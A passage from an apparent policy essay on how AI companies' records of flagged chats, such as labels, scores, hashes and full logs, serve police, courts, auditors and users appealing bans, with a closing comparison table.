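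The reports also misled the public. The CyberTipline form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies tick it for anything from an AI-made image to an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. *The New York Times* treated the total as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill cited its article. Amazon has since confirmed that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon's sparse reports and NCMEC's form, which is fair, because a label with several meanings is hard to interpret without details.

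NCMEC's labelling shows how much the content can add to a report. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had marked just over 11,000 that way. NCMEC could correct the labelling only because it had the files.

OpenAI recommends that each report include the account, the file and its hash, the prompt, the relevant times and locations, and enough of the surrounding chat to make the context clear. It also recommends combining everything about one person or incident in a single report, so an investigator doesn't have to connect fifty separate ones.

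A first report can be useful without containing all the evidence for a trial. Google's report on Lowers included an internet address, which led police to his parents' home and then to his flat in another state. Prosecutors charged him over material from that flat, not over the files in the report. The case supports keeping a modest record, provided it can identify someone. Cases can also be slow. Lowers uploaded the files in September 2019, a sheriff's office left the report untouched for about half a year, and he confessed in December 2020. If Google had deleted the surrounding records after 90 days, they would have been gone before any investigator asked for them.

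### Proving what a chat said

Once a case reaches court, someone has to prove that the chat log is genuine. American rules of evidence require enough proof for a jury to find that a document is what the party presenting it says it is. Lawyers often establish this through a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it. For a flagged conversation, the process might go like this:

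1. When a reviewer decides to keep the conversation, the system exports all of it, with the account, times and model version, and computes a cryptographic hash.
2. The system records the name of each person who later opens, copies or sends the file.
3. The police compute the hash again when they receive the file, and an expert does so before the trial.

The Eleventh Circuit has quoted a 2018 decision that calls hash matching "an established method for authenticating digital evidence". The federal rules allow a qualified person to certify in writing a copy authenticated this way, so the company may not have to send an engineer to testify.

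The hash doesn't show whether the log was accurate to begin with. If a classifier cut off an answer halfway through, the log should separate what the model generated from what appeared on the user's screen. Otherwise a prosecutor might accuse a defendant of receiving instructions the defendant never saw.

The log also has to connect the conversation to a person, since someone else might have used the account. Richard Brillhart claimed that his roommate had framed him and had access to his email and phone. But investigators had found selfies in the accounts, his birth date in the usernames and a recovery phone number linked to him. In a chatbot case, a remark about the user's job or family a few messages before the dangerous request might provide similar evidence. A company that removes personal remarks to protect privacy may therefore remove evidence of who was typing, including evidence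 that could clear an innocent account holder.

A case may still be possible if the company has deleted the conversation. The federal rules normally require the original or a reliable copy to prove what a document said, but they allow other evidence if the original no longer exists, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. A reviewer who read the chat before routine deletion could therefore testify about it. The reviewer's written note might be admissible as a business record, although the defence could object more strongly to a note written specifically for the police. Detailed notes would help, but nobody could check whether the reviewer had misremembered or misunderstood the conversation.

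A score is much weaker evidence. Suppose all that survives is "biology, 94 out of 100". The defence can ask which version of the classifier produced the score, how often that version was wrong and whether anyone had tested it on similar conversations. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning about hash matching, the prosecution should have to answer with evidence. Anthropic may keep its scores for seven years, so it would need to keep each old classifier's test results for as long. Even if it also kept the classifier, it couldn't rerun it on the conversation, because the text would be gone.

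Missing text would also hurt the defendant, who could challenge the classifier's general reliability but couldn't show that this particular chat was about a novel or a vaccine. In a criminal trial, it will usually hurt the prosecution more, because the prosecution has to prove guilt, but a person trying to reverse a ban or clear their name at work doesn't have that protection.

### What an auditor can check

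Outside assessors of AI companies mostly examine models, not misuse records. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that help confirm claims about the models' capabilities and safeguards. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, lists the material OpenAI provided for a June 2026 assessment as access to the model, a version without some safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list does not include user logs. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

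An auditor of misuse monitoring would need different material. Suppose a company received 10,000 flags in a year, banned 1,000 users and dismissed the other 9,000 flags. An auditor with only the labels and dates could check whether staff met their deadlines and treated similar scores alike. These checks would expose a careless or understaffed team, but they would not show whether the team's decisions were correct.

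Reading a sample at the company's office would help the auditor considerably. If the auditor picked 300 of the 9,000 dismissed flags at random and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissals were wrong, though that could still mean nearly 90 mistakes. Reading the sample would take 50 hours at ten minutes per conversation, and no hazardous content would leave the building.

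The company might still replace an embarrassing conversation before the auditor saw it. A hash commitment would prevent this if the company gave the auditor a numbered list of conversation hashes each month and the auditor picked the sample from it. The company would have to keep the listed conversations until the audit, and any it could not produce would count as a failure.

A random sample is almost useless for finding attacks that the classifier missed. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is an attack, an auditor who reads 300 has a 97% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 30,000. An auditor would do better to run different detection software over the full logs inside the company's own systems and read only what it flags. Anthropic did something similar when it used a newer model to search its contractors' old transcripts.

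Audits are harder to arrange when customers keep the logs. If the AI company receives only an alert's category and severity, an auditor at the company can check how it responded to the alert but not whether the alert was correct. To check that, the auditor would need permission from a sample of customers to read their logs, and customers with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

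### Appealing when the company can't see the chat

Appeals raise a similar problem, because OpenAI may act on an alert from Private Safety Processing without seeing the conversation. A bank with good records and its own lawyers can share its logs on appeal easily enough, but a small firm may never have set up logging.

The customer could also submit 40 innocent exchanges and omit the one that caused the alert. If OpenAI kept a numbered hash of every exchange, it could confirm that the 40 were genuine and see which one was missing. The customer would then have to produce the missing exchange or explain why it couldn't.

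If the customer can't legally send the conversation to the AI company, an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could read it and report only whether the ban was justified. Another option is to run a second classifier on the customer's copy and share only the result. This would catch some errors, but the second classifier may repeat the first one's mistakes if both were trained on similar examples.

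If the company chose to delete a conversation and no other copy exists, it seems unfair to make the user prove that a score was wrong. The company could therefore refuse to make a ban permanent based on a score alone, and restore access with closer monitoring if neither side can produce the text. But an attacker could exploit that rule by deleting their own logs and appealing. So the company should give the benefit of the doubt to users whose records it deleted, and not to customers who promised to keep their own logs but did not.

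The table compares how useful each kind of record is to each of these groups. "Held by someone else" means a customer or another custodian has the full conversation.

| | Label or score | Hash | Full content, held by someone else | Full content, held by the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Weak: a lead at best, and only with account details | Useful: a match to a known file can support a warrant | Good, unless the holder is the suspect and deletes it | Best: in most cases police can immediately open what staff have viewed |
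| Criminal court | Poor: it can't prove what anyone wrote | Limited: it can show that a surviving copy is unaltered | Good, if the holder can show where the log has been | Best, though prosecutors must still prove who was typing |
| Auditor | Limited: it shows speed and consistency, not accuracy | Limited: it stops the company from swapping a sampled case | Uncertain: customers have to agree to open their logs | Best: the auditor can check decisions and search for missed attacks |
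| User appealing a ban | Poor: nobody can tell whether the flag was a mistake | Useful only if the user has kept a copy | Good, if the user can get the log and may share it | Good: a reviewer can read what the user wrote, in context |
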